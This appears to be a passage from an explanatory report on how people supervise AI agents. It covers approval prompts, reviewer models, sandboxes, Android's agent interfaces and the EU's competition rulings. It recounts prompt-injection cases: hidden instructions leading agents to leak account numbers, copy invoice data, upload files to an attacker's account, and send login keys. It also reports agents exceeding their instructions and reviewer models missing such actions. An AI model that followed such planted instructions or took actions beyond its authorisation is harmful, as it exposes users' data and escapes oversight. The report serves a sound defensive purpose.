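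Ana could keep the two permissions apart by having the agent sort the papers and save its summary as a file, which she could check and send herself. The agent then couldn't send her data through Mail, but it might still be able to send it over the internet. If it can open web pages, a hidden instruction could get it to visit an address that contains her account number, and the site's owner would receive the number. Tsai uses Little Snitch, a separate program, to block most apps from the network, and so worries less about letting them read files. The firewall built into macOS does not filter outgoing connections. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, Ana could not cut the agent off entirely, because it has to send the text of her papers there to work on them.

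She could also allow access to Mail for the afternoon and revoke it when the job is done. The Mac settings have no option to withdraw the permission automatically, so she would have to remember to do it herself.

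## Approval prompts and how people answer them

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses one action. If Ana's agent has to ask before it sends an email, she can notice that her bank statements are about to go to a stranger. This works only if the prompt appears in time and shows the stranger's address, and if Ana reads it.

### When a prompt appears and what it shows

Developers must first choose what triggers a prompt. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the original rule in Claude Code, which let the agent read files freely but required approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. This gave users many chances to stop a mistake but also interrupted them often. macOS interrupts less because it prompts only once for each combination of app and protected folder.

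Many agents' prompts show the command to be run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper found that weak user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved all actions in advance, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect on the files clear. A few fit both descriptions.

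Even a prompt in plain language can omit what the user most needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into the report. When the agent asks to send the report, the file name and recipient look right, but the prompt does not mention the earlier copying.

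They tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each person answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
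| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which roughly doubled the time they needed. The last design's advantage over the log is uncertain, since the 95 percent credible interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, and they had only 12 to answer.

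### "Always allow"

Many prompts include a button that stops the same question from appearing again. Clicking it turns one approval into a standing permission, and the developer decides how broad that permission is. If a user clicks it when the agent asks to email her accountant, the app might store permission to email only that address, or permission to send any email. In the second case, the agent could later email a thief without prompting her.

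Programmers often grant very broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which is almost as broad because the agent can put any action into a Python script.

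### Who draws the prompt

The agent app usually draws its own approval prompts. It can show the email the agent wants to send and the recipient because the app has access to both. But these prompts are only as reliable as the app's code. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In one, the app ran commands from a project's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the project.

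An operating system can draw the prompt itself and block the action until the user answers. Android did this for app installation when Felt, Ha and colleagues studied it in 2011 in *Android Permissions*. If an unofficial app store left out the list of permissions an app requested, Android's own installer still showed it.

Windows protects its prompt for administrator rights more strongly. By default, it dims the screen and shows the prompt on a separate desktop where ordinary programs cannot click or type, so an agent that controls the mouse cannot approve its own request. Malware can draw a convincing copy of the prompt, but clicking "Yes" on the copy grants no rights, so the copy is dangerous mainly if the user types a password into it.

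However, the operating system has less information about the task, such as whom Ana meant to write to. Its prompt is therefore less informative than one from the agent app, though harder to fake.

### Attention to permissions and warnings

In 2011, Android users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions or cancel the installation. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop. They did not tell the interviewees that the study was about security. They asked each one to install a coupon app on their own phone, waited until they had passed the permissions page, and then asked what had been on it.

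Of the 24 people whose attention could be assessed, four (17 percent) had looked at the permissions list. Ten knew about the list but had not looked, and ten did not know it existed. The survey result was almost the same: 17.5 percent of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

Few people understood the permissions either. Only 8 of 302 respondents answered three multiple-choice questions correctly. The scoring was strict, but about half of all answers were at least partly right. Android's design probably caused some of the errors. It listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and about a third of respondents thought this permission let an app charge their credit card. Still, a fifth of the people in the coffee shop could describe a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

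Three of the ten people who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. Researchers call this habituation, a weaker response to something people see repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they viewed security warnings and found that activity in the visual areas dropped sharply after only the second viewing.

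*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks and found that they heeded permission warnings much less often over time. Warnings that changed their appearance kept working better. People heeded the varied warnings 20 percent more of the time, according to a university press release, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018). But varying the appearance of system prompts makes it harder for people to spot fakes.

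### User Account Control in Windows

Most home users of Windows XP worked as administrators, so any program they started could change the whole system. Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, introduced User Account Control (UAC) to withhold administrator rights from a program until the user approved a prompt. Microsoft turned UAC on by default. The prompt appeared when people installed software, changed certain settings or ran older programs that requested administrator rights unnecessarily.

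People complained about UAC from the start. Apple mocked it in a television advertisement in which a security guard keeps interrupting a man who represents the PC and asks him to "cancel or allow" each thing he says. Websites explained how to switch UAC off.

In October 2008 Microsoft reported that people had seen at least one prompt in half of their sessions during Vista's first months. They approved about 90 percent of the prompts, and Microsoft was concerned that they did so out of habit. But the prompts had also changed how developers wrote software. The number of programs and tasks that triggered one had fallen from about 775,000 to about 168,000. A Microsoft manager had said publicly that annoying users was part of the plan, because it would pressure developers to stop requiring administrator rights.

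Windows 7, released in 2009, prompted users less often. Microsoft added a slider with four levels, and the default level no longer prompted people when they changed most Windows settings themselves. It did this by letting some of its own programs gain administrator rights without a prompt. Testers of an early version showed that malware could exploit this exception, and one script turned UAC off by sending keystrokes. Microsoft fixed that flaw before release. But because it did not consider UAC a security boundary, it left other ways for malware to gain administrator rights through the exempt programs, and malware has used such methods ever since.

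The new default gave less protection to anyone who had read Vista's prompts carefully. People who approved everything lost little, and some of them may have kept UAC on because it bothered them less. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Users who wanted the stricter behaviour could still move the slider to the top, but they now had to know the setting existed.

### Studies of people supervising agents

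*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to Ana's situation. In it, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions involved, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

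One group had to approve or refuse every action, and allowed 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond the tasks. Some of these were harmless. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed it. But 35 percent also let it read private messages, which none of the tasks required.

Another group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data. Yan found that this group blocked fewer of the unnecessary actions. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions that the assistant asked about. The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan recruited extra people for this group later. People in every group reported a high sense of control, so that feeling did not indicate good protection.

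In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid software testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt during a coding task with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they had less to lose than people working on their own projects, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them.

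Programmers describe themselves as more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

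### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* states that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. These rates alone don't show whether users review prompts carefully. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of all requests.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks but only 3 percent of requests for single actions. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since users may reject a plan because they want different work, not because they see a danger. But they do show that the same people will say no when a prompt covers a decision they care about.

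People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. This may be a sensible way to supervise programming, but interrupting an agent can't undo an email it has already sent.

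Programmers can read many of the commands in their prompts, whereas Anthropic does not expect office workers to judge them. Programmers can also run code to see whether it works and often restore an earlier version if it does not. Both differences suggest that consumers like Ana would do worse. However, consumers may see fewer prompts, and most people understand a question about spending $25 better than one about a shell command. The figures from Claude Code show how people respond to many technical prompts, so they are a poor basis for predicting how often Ana would make a mistake.

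### How many harmful actions get through in a year

A simple calculation shows how the number of prompts and the quality of the answers combine:

harmful actions approved per year = prompts per day × 365 × share of prompts that are harmful × chance that the user approves a harmful one

Suppose an agent asks 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. That makes 18,250 prompts a year, about 18 of them harmful. A user who approves 86.4 percent of the harmful ones, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, would allow about 16 harmful actions a year. The table also uses approval rates of 40.3 percent, from the group in Yan's study that was asked to approve every action, and 24.2 percent, from the best prompt design that Hossain and colleagues tested.

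| Assumed prompts per day | 86.4% of harmful requests approved | 40.3% approved | 24.2% approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 15.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 63.1 | 29.4 | 17.7 |

All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody knows what share of a consumer agent's requests are harmful, and the approval rates come from experiments with different people and tasks. "Harmful" could mean anything from a lost draft to an emptied bank account.

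The table also rests on the assumption that fewer prompts means fewer harmful requests. That is true if the agent does less, but if a developer removes only harmless prompts, all 18 harmful requests remain. Anthropic reports that prompts fell by 84 percent after it added a sandbox to Claude Code. If the same reduction in the example removed only harmless prompts, it would leave 8 prompts a day, and one in 160 would be harmful.

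With fewer prompts, the user might pay more attention. If the chance of approving a harmful request fell from 95 percent to 83 percent, the rates for late and early prompts in Anthropic's experiment, the number of harmful requests approved each year would fall from about 17 to 15. Fewer prompts would save a lot of time but prevent few mistakes, unless people also improved for other reasons or the sandbox blocked some of the harm.

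### Asking only before irreversible actions

A developer can reserve prompts for actions that the user cannot undo. Google's Gemini, for example, prompts the user before it completes a purchase. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the actions its models took through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. Much of that work was software development, and a personal agent that sends emails and buys things would probably take irreversible actions more often.

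The weakness of prompting only for certain actions is that someone has to decide which ones. Reading a file changes nothing, and in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1 percent of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. But once an agent has read the user's bank statements, it can leak them through any channel that does not trigger a prompt.

Sorting actions automatically is also unreliable. Yan had a language model classify tools by their descriptions and simulated a user who had banned one kind of action. The system failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, and stopped 4 percent of those it should have let through. Yan did not test misleading descriptions, which an attacker might use.

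### Working freely inside a sandbox

A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary because it limits the damage an agent can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that commands in Claude Code's sandbox can run without approval as long as they use only permitted folders and sites. If a command tries to access others, the user gets a prompt.

The agent can still damage files inside the sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Cowork reduces this risk with a folder setting that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them, although the agent could still overwrite them.

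A permitted connection can also leak data. Anthropic describes an attack on Cowork in which a malicious file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic because Cowork needs them to function. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account without leaving the sandbox. Anthropic now blocks requests that use any key except the one issued for that session.

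### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's auto mode has another model review actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first lets through actions it classes as safe, such as reading files or editing them within the project. The reviewing model checks the rest quickly, then reasons more carefully about anything it has flagged as suspicious. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read. An instruction hidden in an invoice therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly.

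In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not necessarily include permission to delete its history.

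Auto mode's later results were better. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, while the people blocked 13.6 percent. Anthropic then made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its consumer plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. Anthropic sells the product and chose the tests, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

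Anthropic also paid an outside company to test prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with auto mode on. These models also resisted nearly all the attacks without it, so the test provides little evidence of the reviewer's effect. The effect of automatic review is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Codex's own automatic review.

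A reviewer that looks for the user's consent can fail if an attacker deceives the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague a harmless-looking request to paste into Claude Code. The request included an instruction to send login keys to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic points out that its model-based defences had nothing unusual to detect, because the instruction came from the user. Only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the transfer.

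The reviewer can also pass doubtful cases to the user, as auto mode does after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Yan tested a similar arrangement with a third group of participants. The reviewing model referred all seven unnecessary actions to them, and they approved 46 percent.

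## Phone assistants, privileged access and competition law

On a phone, the operating system controls whether an agent can act in other apps. Android and iOS run apps in a mandatory sandbox, so an agent Ana installs on her phone cannot read the messages in her mail app or press its Send button unless the system provides a way. Android has recently added two ways, AppFunctions and Computer Control. Google limits which assistants can use them, and this affects both Ana's security and which companies can offer her a useful assistant.

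### AppFunctions

AppFunctions lets an Android app offer named actions that an assistant can call. The developer of a mail app might write a function for sending a message and describe the information it needs, such as the recipient and the text. Android adds this description to an index on the phone. When Ana asks her assistant to email her accountant, the assistant finds the function in the index and fills in the details, and the mail app sends the message with its own code. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives an example from Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, where Google's assistant Gemini can fetch pictures of the user's cat from the Gallery app without opening the app.

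The developer utzcoz traced these calls through Android's source code. Android first verifies the calling app's identity. It then checks any policy set by an employer, whether the assistant has permission to use this particular app, and whether the function is switched on. It connects the two apps only after these checks, then logs the call.

Any developer can offer functions for assistants to call, but Android lets only the few assistants on an allowlist call them. The list identifies each assistant by name and signing certificate, and Google can update it remotely. Android stores a separate decision for each pairing of a listed assistant and an app, so a user can give an assistant access to her mail but not her photos. Some of these permissions can be granted before the phone is sold, but the user's refusal overrides them.

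An assistant that uses AppFunctions can do only what the app's developer has written a function for. If the mail app has no function for deleting messages, a hidden instruction can't make the assistant delete them this way. But a function for sending messages will send to any recipient the assistant supplies, even a thief, unless the mail app asks Ana first.

The log would be little help to her afterwards. According to utzcoz, it records which assistant called which app, when, for how long, and whether a user's request or a schedule triggered the call. It can include a link to the original conversation, but it has no field for an email's recipient. Android keeps the entries for seven days.

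### Computer Control

Computer Control also works with the many apps that offer no functions yet, because the assistant uses the app's ordinary screen. It looks at screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text, much as Copilot Actions does on Windows. This happens on a virtual display that exists only in the phone's memory, so Ana can keep using the real screen.

According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, the assistant first requests a session for up to six apps, which it will use one after another. Android asks Ana for permission and starts the session only if she agrees. The assistant then opens an app on the virtual display, takes a screenshot, chooses an action and repeats this until it finishes the task. It can hand control to Ana, for example to confirm a payment, and she can also take over herself. Google's guide gives a limit of one session at a time, but utzcoz found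 a limit of five in the source code.

Android enforces several limits from outside the assistant. In the stricter of two modes that utzcoz found, only the apps Ana approved for the session can open on the virtual display. In both modes, Android keeps its own permission dialogs off that display, so the assistant cannot approve its own requests for more access. A session cannot start while the phone is locked, and it ends if the assistant crashes. 9to5Google found text in a version of Android 16 for a warning, with a button to stop the task, that appears when the user opens an app the assistant is using.

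Android sets no further limits on what an assistant can do inside an approved app. An assistant that can use the mail app can read any message it can scroll to and press any button. The app's developer does not have to do anything to enable this, and Google's guide describes no way for the developer to refuse.

Computer Control also has the stricter rule about which assistants can use it. An assistant needs a special permission that Ana cannot grant. Android grants this permission only to apps signed with certificates the system already recognises, and Google reserves it in its documentation for an assistant that the phone's maker has preloaded. ChatGPT installed from the app store therefore cannot use Computer Control, even if Ana trusts it more than Gemini.

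| | AppFunctions | Computer Control |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Call actions that the app's developer has defined | Use anything on the screen of an approved app |
| Work for the app's developer | Write and describe each function | None |
| Which assistants can use it | Those on Android's allowlist | Those preloaded by the phone's maker |
| The user's consent | Separate for each assistant and app | A dialog for the apps in a session, with an "Always Allow" button |
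| What the user can see | Nothing during the call, but Android logs it | A live view of the app's screen |

### Google's rules for Gemini

In May 2026 Google published the rules that Gemini follows when it acts in other apps. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google says that Gemini starts a task only when the user tells it to, and can work only in the apps the user allows. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before it buys anything. While Gemini operates an app, a notification that the user cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen. Google also said that Android's Privacy Dashboard would "soon" show which assistants had been active in the last 24 hours and which apps they had used.

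Some of these rules would work better than others if a hidden instruction misled Gemini. Android can restrict Gemini to the chosen apps whatever the model does. Confirmation before a purchase depends much more on Gemini, which has to recognise that a tap will spend money and stop before making it. Android registers only a tap at some point on the screen. The May rules also mention only purchases. In February, McCullough had described alerts before "sensitive tasks", a broader category that might include sending an email with bank statements attached.

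The notification helps only if Ana looks at her phone during the few seconds it takes to send an email. The planned history would show that Gemini had used the mail app, but she would expect that, since she had asked for an email. Google also said it was building new defences into Android against prompt injection, similar to those in its Chrome browser, but did not describe how they would work.

The first version, announced in February 2026, let Gemini operate only a selection of food delivery, grocery and taxi apps, on the Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones in the United States and Korea. The short list of apps probably protected early users more than any of the other rules, because a manipulated assistant could place a wrong order but could not access a mail or banking app through this feature.

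Google planned to reach more phones and users with Android 17, and said in May that a setting to turn on automation for individual apps would follow later in the year. Computer Control is still unfinished as a product for other companies. Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* calls it an "upcoming" interface, although Gemini has used screen automation since the February preview. In May, Google was also still planning the activity history and gave no release date for it.

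### App Intents and Siri

Apple's counterpart to AppFunctions is App Intents, which it introduced in 2022. Developers define actions that their apps can perform, and Siri, the Shortcuts app and Apple's search function can run them. A developer can make an action require the user's confirmation or an unlocked phone. As on Android, these limits depend on how carefully the developer has written each action.

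An assistant Ana installs on an iPhone cannot call other apps' intents in the same way. It can offer its own actions to Siri or start a shortcut she has set up, but it cannot look through her apps for useful actions and run them. iOS also doesn't give ordinary apps an equivalent of Computer Control. So ChatGPT on an iPhone is mostly limited to its own app and the online services Ana connects to it.

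In June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of the assistant, for iOS 27 and its other systems. The new version can do more with the access Apple gives it, which widens the gap between Siri and the assistants users install. Apple made a much more detailed case for keeping that access to itself the same year, when it objected to European plans for Android.

### The security case for restricting access

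Apple (2026) objected to the plans in a May response to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The plans concerned only Android, but Apple plainly feared that the same rules might later apply to iOS. It mainly argued that an app that can operate other apps gets around the sandbox, so an attacker who took over that app could also reach the mail app, the banking app and the system settings.

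Criminals have used this kind of access before. Apple cites SharkBot, malware that misused Android's accessibility service, which lets screen readers and similar aids read and operate other apps. The malware intercepted login codes and filled in transfers in real banking apps. The transfers looked to the bank like the customer's own. If any app could request Computer Control, criminals would have another way to do the same.

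An AI assistant adds a risk even when its developer is honest, because a hidden instruction in an email can make the assistant act against its user's interests. Apple also argues that consent screens cannot make up for this risk, because people cannot judge how several lasting permissions will work together. Research on Android's old permission list and on approval prompts supports Apple's argument about consent screens.

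Preloading at least reduces the number of companies that can make such mistakes. A phone maker chooses one or a few assistants and has its own reputation at stake. It can test them before the phone goes on sale, more thoroughly than anyone could check every app in an app store.

These arguments are strongest for malware, because its makers would have little chance of getting it preloaded on a phone. They are weaker for prompt injection, where the risk depends on how well the particular assistant resists it. Apple cites the 2026 public prompt injection competition in support of its case, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst there, and the best result came from a model made by Anthropic, which makes no phones. Google has released much newer models since, so the result is weak evidence about Gemini today. But it does show that preloading an assistant doesn't prove that it resists attacks.

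Keeping rivals out of Computer Control can also push them towards riskier methods. An assistant that cannot get a virtual display may ask to use the accessibility service instead, which gives it access to much more than six approved apps. Google has been restricting that service because of malware, so some rivals may have no way to operate other apps, while others may use a method with fewer protections than Gemini has.

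### The case that the restriction favours Google

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* states that many key Android features are almost exclusively available to Google's own assistant, Gemini. According to Google's documentation, phone makers can preload a different assistant, but that does not help companies whose assistants people have to install themselves. The restriction matters because about 60 percent of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone.

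Rivals cannot easily avoid Google's rule because most people carry only one phone, according to the Brussels research institute Bruegel (2026). An assistant that cannot work properly on that phone has no other way to reach them. To escape the rule, Ana would have to buy an iPhone, where Apple reserves similar access for Siri.

A phone assistant needs several kinds of access at once. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, divides them into a way for the user to activate it, information about what the user is doing, the ability to act in apps, and enough memory and processing power. A rival assistant that lacks any one of these could be uncompetitive. For example, if ChatGPT writes a better email than Gemini but only Gemini can send it, a user may well use Gemini for both writing and sending.

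The restriction can even weaken security. Suppose an independent test found that another company's assistant resisted hidden instructions much better than Gemini. Ana could install that assistant but could not run it on the protected virtual display, so she would have to choose between the safer model and the safer way of operating apps.

ITIF, an American think tank that opposed the Commission's plans, argues that forced access would weaken the incentive to develop new features and treat Google like a public utility (ITIF, 2026). The argument has some merit, because Google gains less from inventing a function if it must give it to competitors for free as soon as Gemini gets it. But rivals also have little reason to build better assistants if the features that make them better won't work on most phones.

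### What the Commission asked of Google

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the Android features that its own services use. On January 27, 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), a decision specifying these obligations is binding, but the proceedings do not determine whether Google has broken the law and cannot lead to a fine.

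The Commission published draft measures on April 27. The Star's *EU tells Google to open Android to AI rivals* (2026) quotes the Commission's examples of what a rival assistant should be able to do, including "sending an email using the user's preferred email app" and ordering food. Google criticised the draft immediately. In May Apple objected that the draft relied on users' consent and left Android too little room to check which apps should get access.

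The final decision followed on July 16. It covers 11 features by the Commission's count, although Wolters Kluwer counts 12. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass a security check first.

| Purpose | Features that Google must open | Security check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Calling the assistant | Long press on the home button; a spoken wake word | No |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store for assistants; suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
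| Understanding the situation | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Acting | Named actions in apps (AppFunctions); screen automation (Computer Control); system settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's AI models on the phone; the rival's own models; running in the background | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, including on Android phones from other makers. It cannot limit access to the phone's default assistant or make access needlessly awkward for users. When Gemini gets a new function within one of these features, rivals must get it at the same time. Most of the changes must arrive with Android 18, by August 1, 2027. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

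*Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Google fiercely opposed the decision. Google warned that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safeguards in the phone's hardware and could lead to a security catastrophe. The Commission answered such concerns by pointing to user consent, existing EU privacy and security laws, and the checks it had allowed for sensitive features.

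### The security exception

Google must publish draft conditions for the security check by February 1, 2027, and final ones by May 1. It must then decide on each application within four weeks. The conditions must be objective and the same for every applicant, and Google cannot add commercial demands. The Commission says independent organisations will certify assistants alongside Google.

According to Wolters Kluwer, Google may require, for example, that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and that its developer keep up with newly discovered weaknesses and have a process for testing against them. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm. Apple had complained that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a bad actor, and the final decision addresses at least part of that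 objection.

For Ana, this kind of check would be better than a complete ban or a consent screen alone. It would test how secure an assistant is, whereas the present rule depends only on who installed it. But the Commission's summary does not mention a similar check for Gemini, so Google might never have to show that its assistant meets the standard.

Wolters Kluwer's main objection is that Google would be judging its own competitors. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and chooses the body that hears appeals. The conditions are also vague. A regulator can easily test whether an app has a certain permission, but there is no agreed way to measure "adequately hardened". Google could use that vagueness to delay a safe rival, and a certifier could approve an unsafe one without clearly breaking a rule.

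Test results could make the standard more precise. Google might require that attacks succeed no more often against a rival assistant than against Gemini when both are tested with the same apps and attackers. The test would need frequent updates because attackers change their methods, and developers could train a model to do well on a known test. Even so, a rejected company could check a measured result much more easily than a general judgement that its assistant was not secure enough.

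The exception has a gap because live input from the microphone, camera and screen is not among the five features that can require a certificate. If a malicious app persuaded Ana to allow screen access, it could copy her bank details as she read them, without operating another app. The app would be subject to the same consent conditions as Google's services, and the DMA still lets Google take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system. It is unclear how much those general rules would let Google check individual apps.

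Outsiders will also find it hard to see how Google carries out the decision. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. Wolters Kluwer notes that under the final decision, Google has to supply a public version only of its final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

### Google's appeal

Google has challenged the decision and a separate order to share search data at the EU's General Court in Luxembourg. Google argues that the orders would undermine privacy safeguards and create security risks for Europeans, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. In *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, Sood (2026) writes that if the Android changes go ahead, users could eventually choose an assistant such as ChatGPT and call it by voice.

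An appeal to the General Court does not automatically suspend a decision, so Google has to keep preparing for 2027 unless the court orders otherwise. Little changes for Ana before then, even if she lives in the EU. If she lives elsewhere, the decision does not protect her choice, although Google could offer the same access worldwide to avoid maintaining two versions of Android.

### Siri AI in the European Union

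The Commission had already made a similar decision about Apple in March 2025, mainly concerning connected devices such as headphones and watches. In that decision, it took a stricter view of security exceptions. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission wrote that a gatekeeper could not be left to decide which companies benefit from access. The Wolters Kluwer analysis suggests that the Commission may have been more flexible with Google because it considers AI agents riskier than accessories. That would be a sensible distinction, because an agent can take actions that headphones cannot, such as sending an email.

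In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that Siri AI would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with the new operating systems. Apple said regulators had accepted none of its proposals for launching Siri AI while safely supporting other assistants. It still planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and Vision headsets. The DMA's access rules do not apply to those devices because the Commission has not designated their operating systems.

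The Commission did not accept that the law was to blame, and each side held the other responsible for the delay (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke by video on June 30, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reports that the feature remained blocked. In August, Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, found that the Commission's published answers were rather different from Apple's account.

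The delay protects European iPhone users from anything Siri AI might do wrong in their apps only because they cannot use it. It does not protect people who turn instead to agents with weaker safeguards on their computers. Apple is offering Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac, where an agent can often reach more files than on a phone. This makes it harder to believe that security alone explains the delay, although Apple objects to opening iOS to other assistants, not to Siri AI itself.

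In its response on Android, Apple suggested another way to open a phone to rival assistants. A trusted agent built into the operating system would receive requests from other assistants, check them and carry out those it considered safe. ChatGPT could ask this agent to send a user's email without having access to the mail app. Users could call rival assistants and see their results in the same ways as with the vendor's own assistant.

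Routing assistants' requests through a system agent would protect apps from a malicious assistant better than direct access does. But the system agent would probably be an AI model too, and a hidden instruction might mislead it. The agent's maker would also see what users of rival assistants ask for and decide which requests to refuse. The fairness of the arrangement would depend largely on whether Siri had to go through the same agent.

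### The older dispute over the Windows kernel

Microsoft has had a similar dispute with makers of security software for about twenty years. Antivirus programs traditionally ran partly in the Windows kernel, where they could monitor every other program and were hard for malware to switch off. Some changed the kernel's own code to do this. In 2005 Microsoft began blocking such changes in 64-bit versions of Windows because they could make the system unstable and because malware used the same techniques.

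Symantec and McAfee, two large antivirus companies, objected to the block in 2006. Microsoft was about to sell its own security products, and they feared it was using safety as an excuse to weaken its competitors. The European Commission was also watching the new version of Windows closely. Microsoft kept the block but agreed to create official interfaces that would give security programs the information they needed. In 2009 it promised the Commission that other companies' security products could use the same Windows interfaces as its own.

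Kernel access stayed common. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that made its kernel driver read memory it should not have read, causing one of the largest computer failures ever. The same error in an ordinary program would have crashed only that program, but in the kernel it stopped the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices failed, and the failures disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. No attacker was involved. The update did not affect Macs, and Apple had spent several years moving other companies' security software out of the macOS kernel.

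A Microsoft spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the 2009 agreement prevented Microsoft from closing Windows as Apple had closed macOS. The Commission answered that Microsoft was free to change its security design within competition law and had never raised the concern with it. The agreement's text partly supports the Commission, because it requires equal access to the interfaces that Microsoft's own products use but does not guarantee anyone kernel access.

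Some security companies worried that Microsoft might remove them from the kernel but keep its own product, Defender, there, which could leave customers without an equally effective alternative. Microsoft met with several of them in September 2024, and in 2025 it began testing a platform with selected partners that lets security products run outside the kernel, where a crash should no longer take down the whole computer. Some companies still wanted the option of kernel access because programs outside the kernel may be slower or easier for malware to disable.

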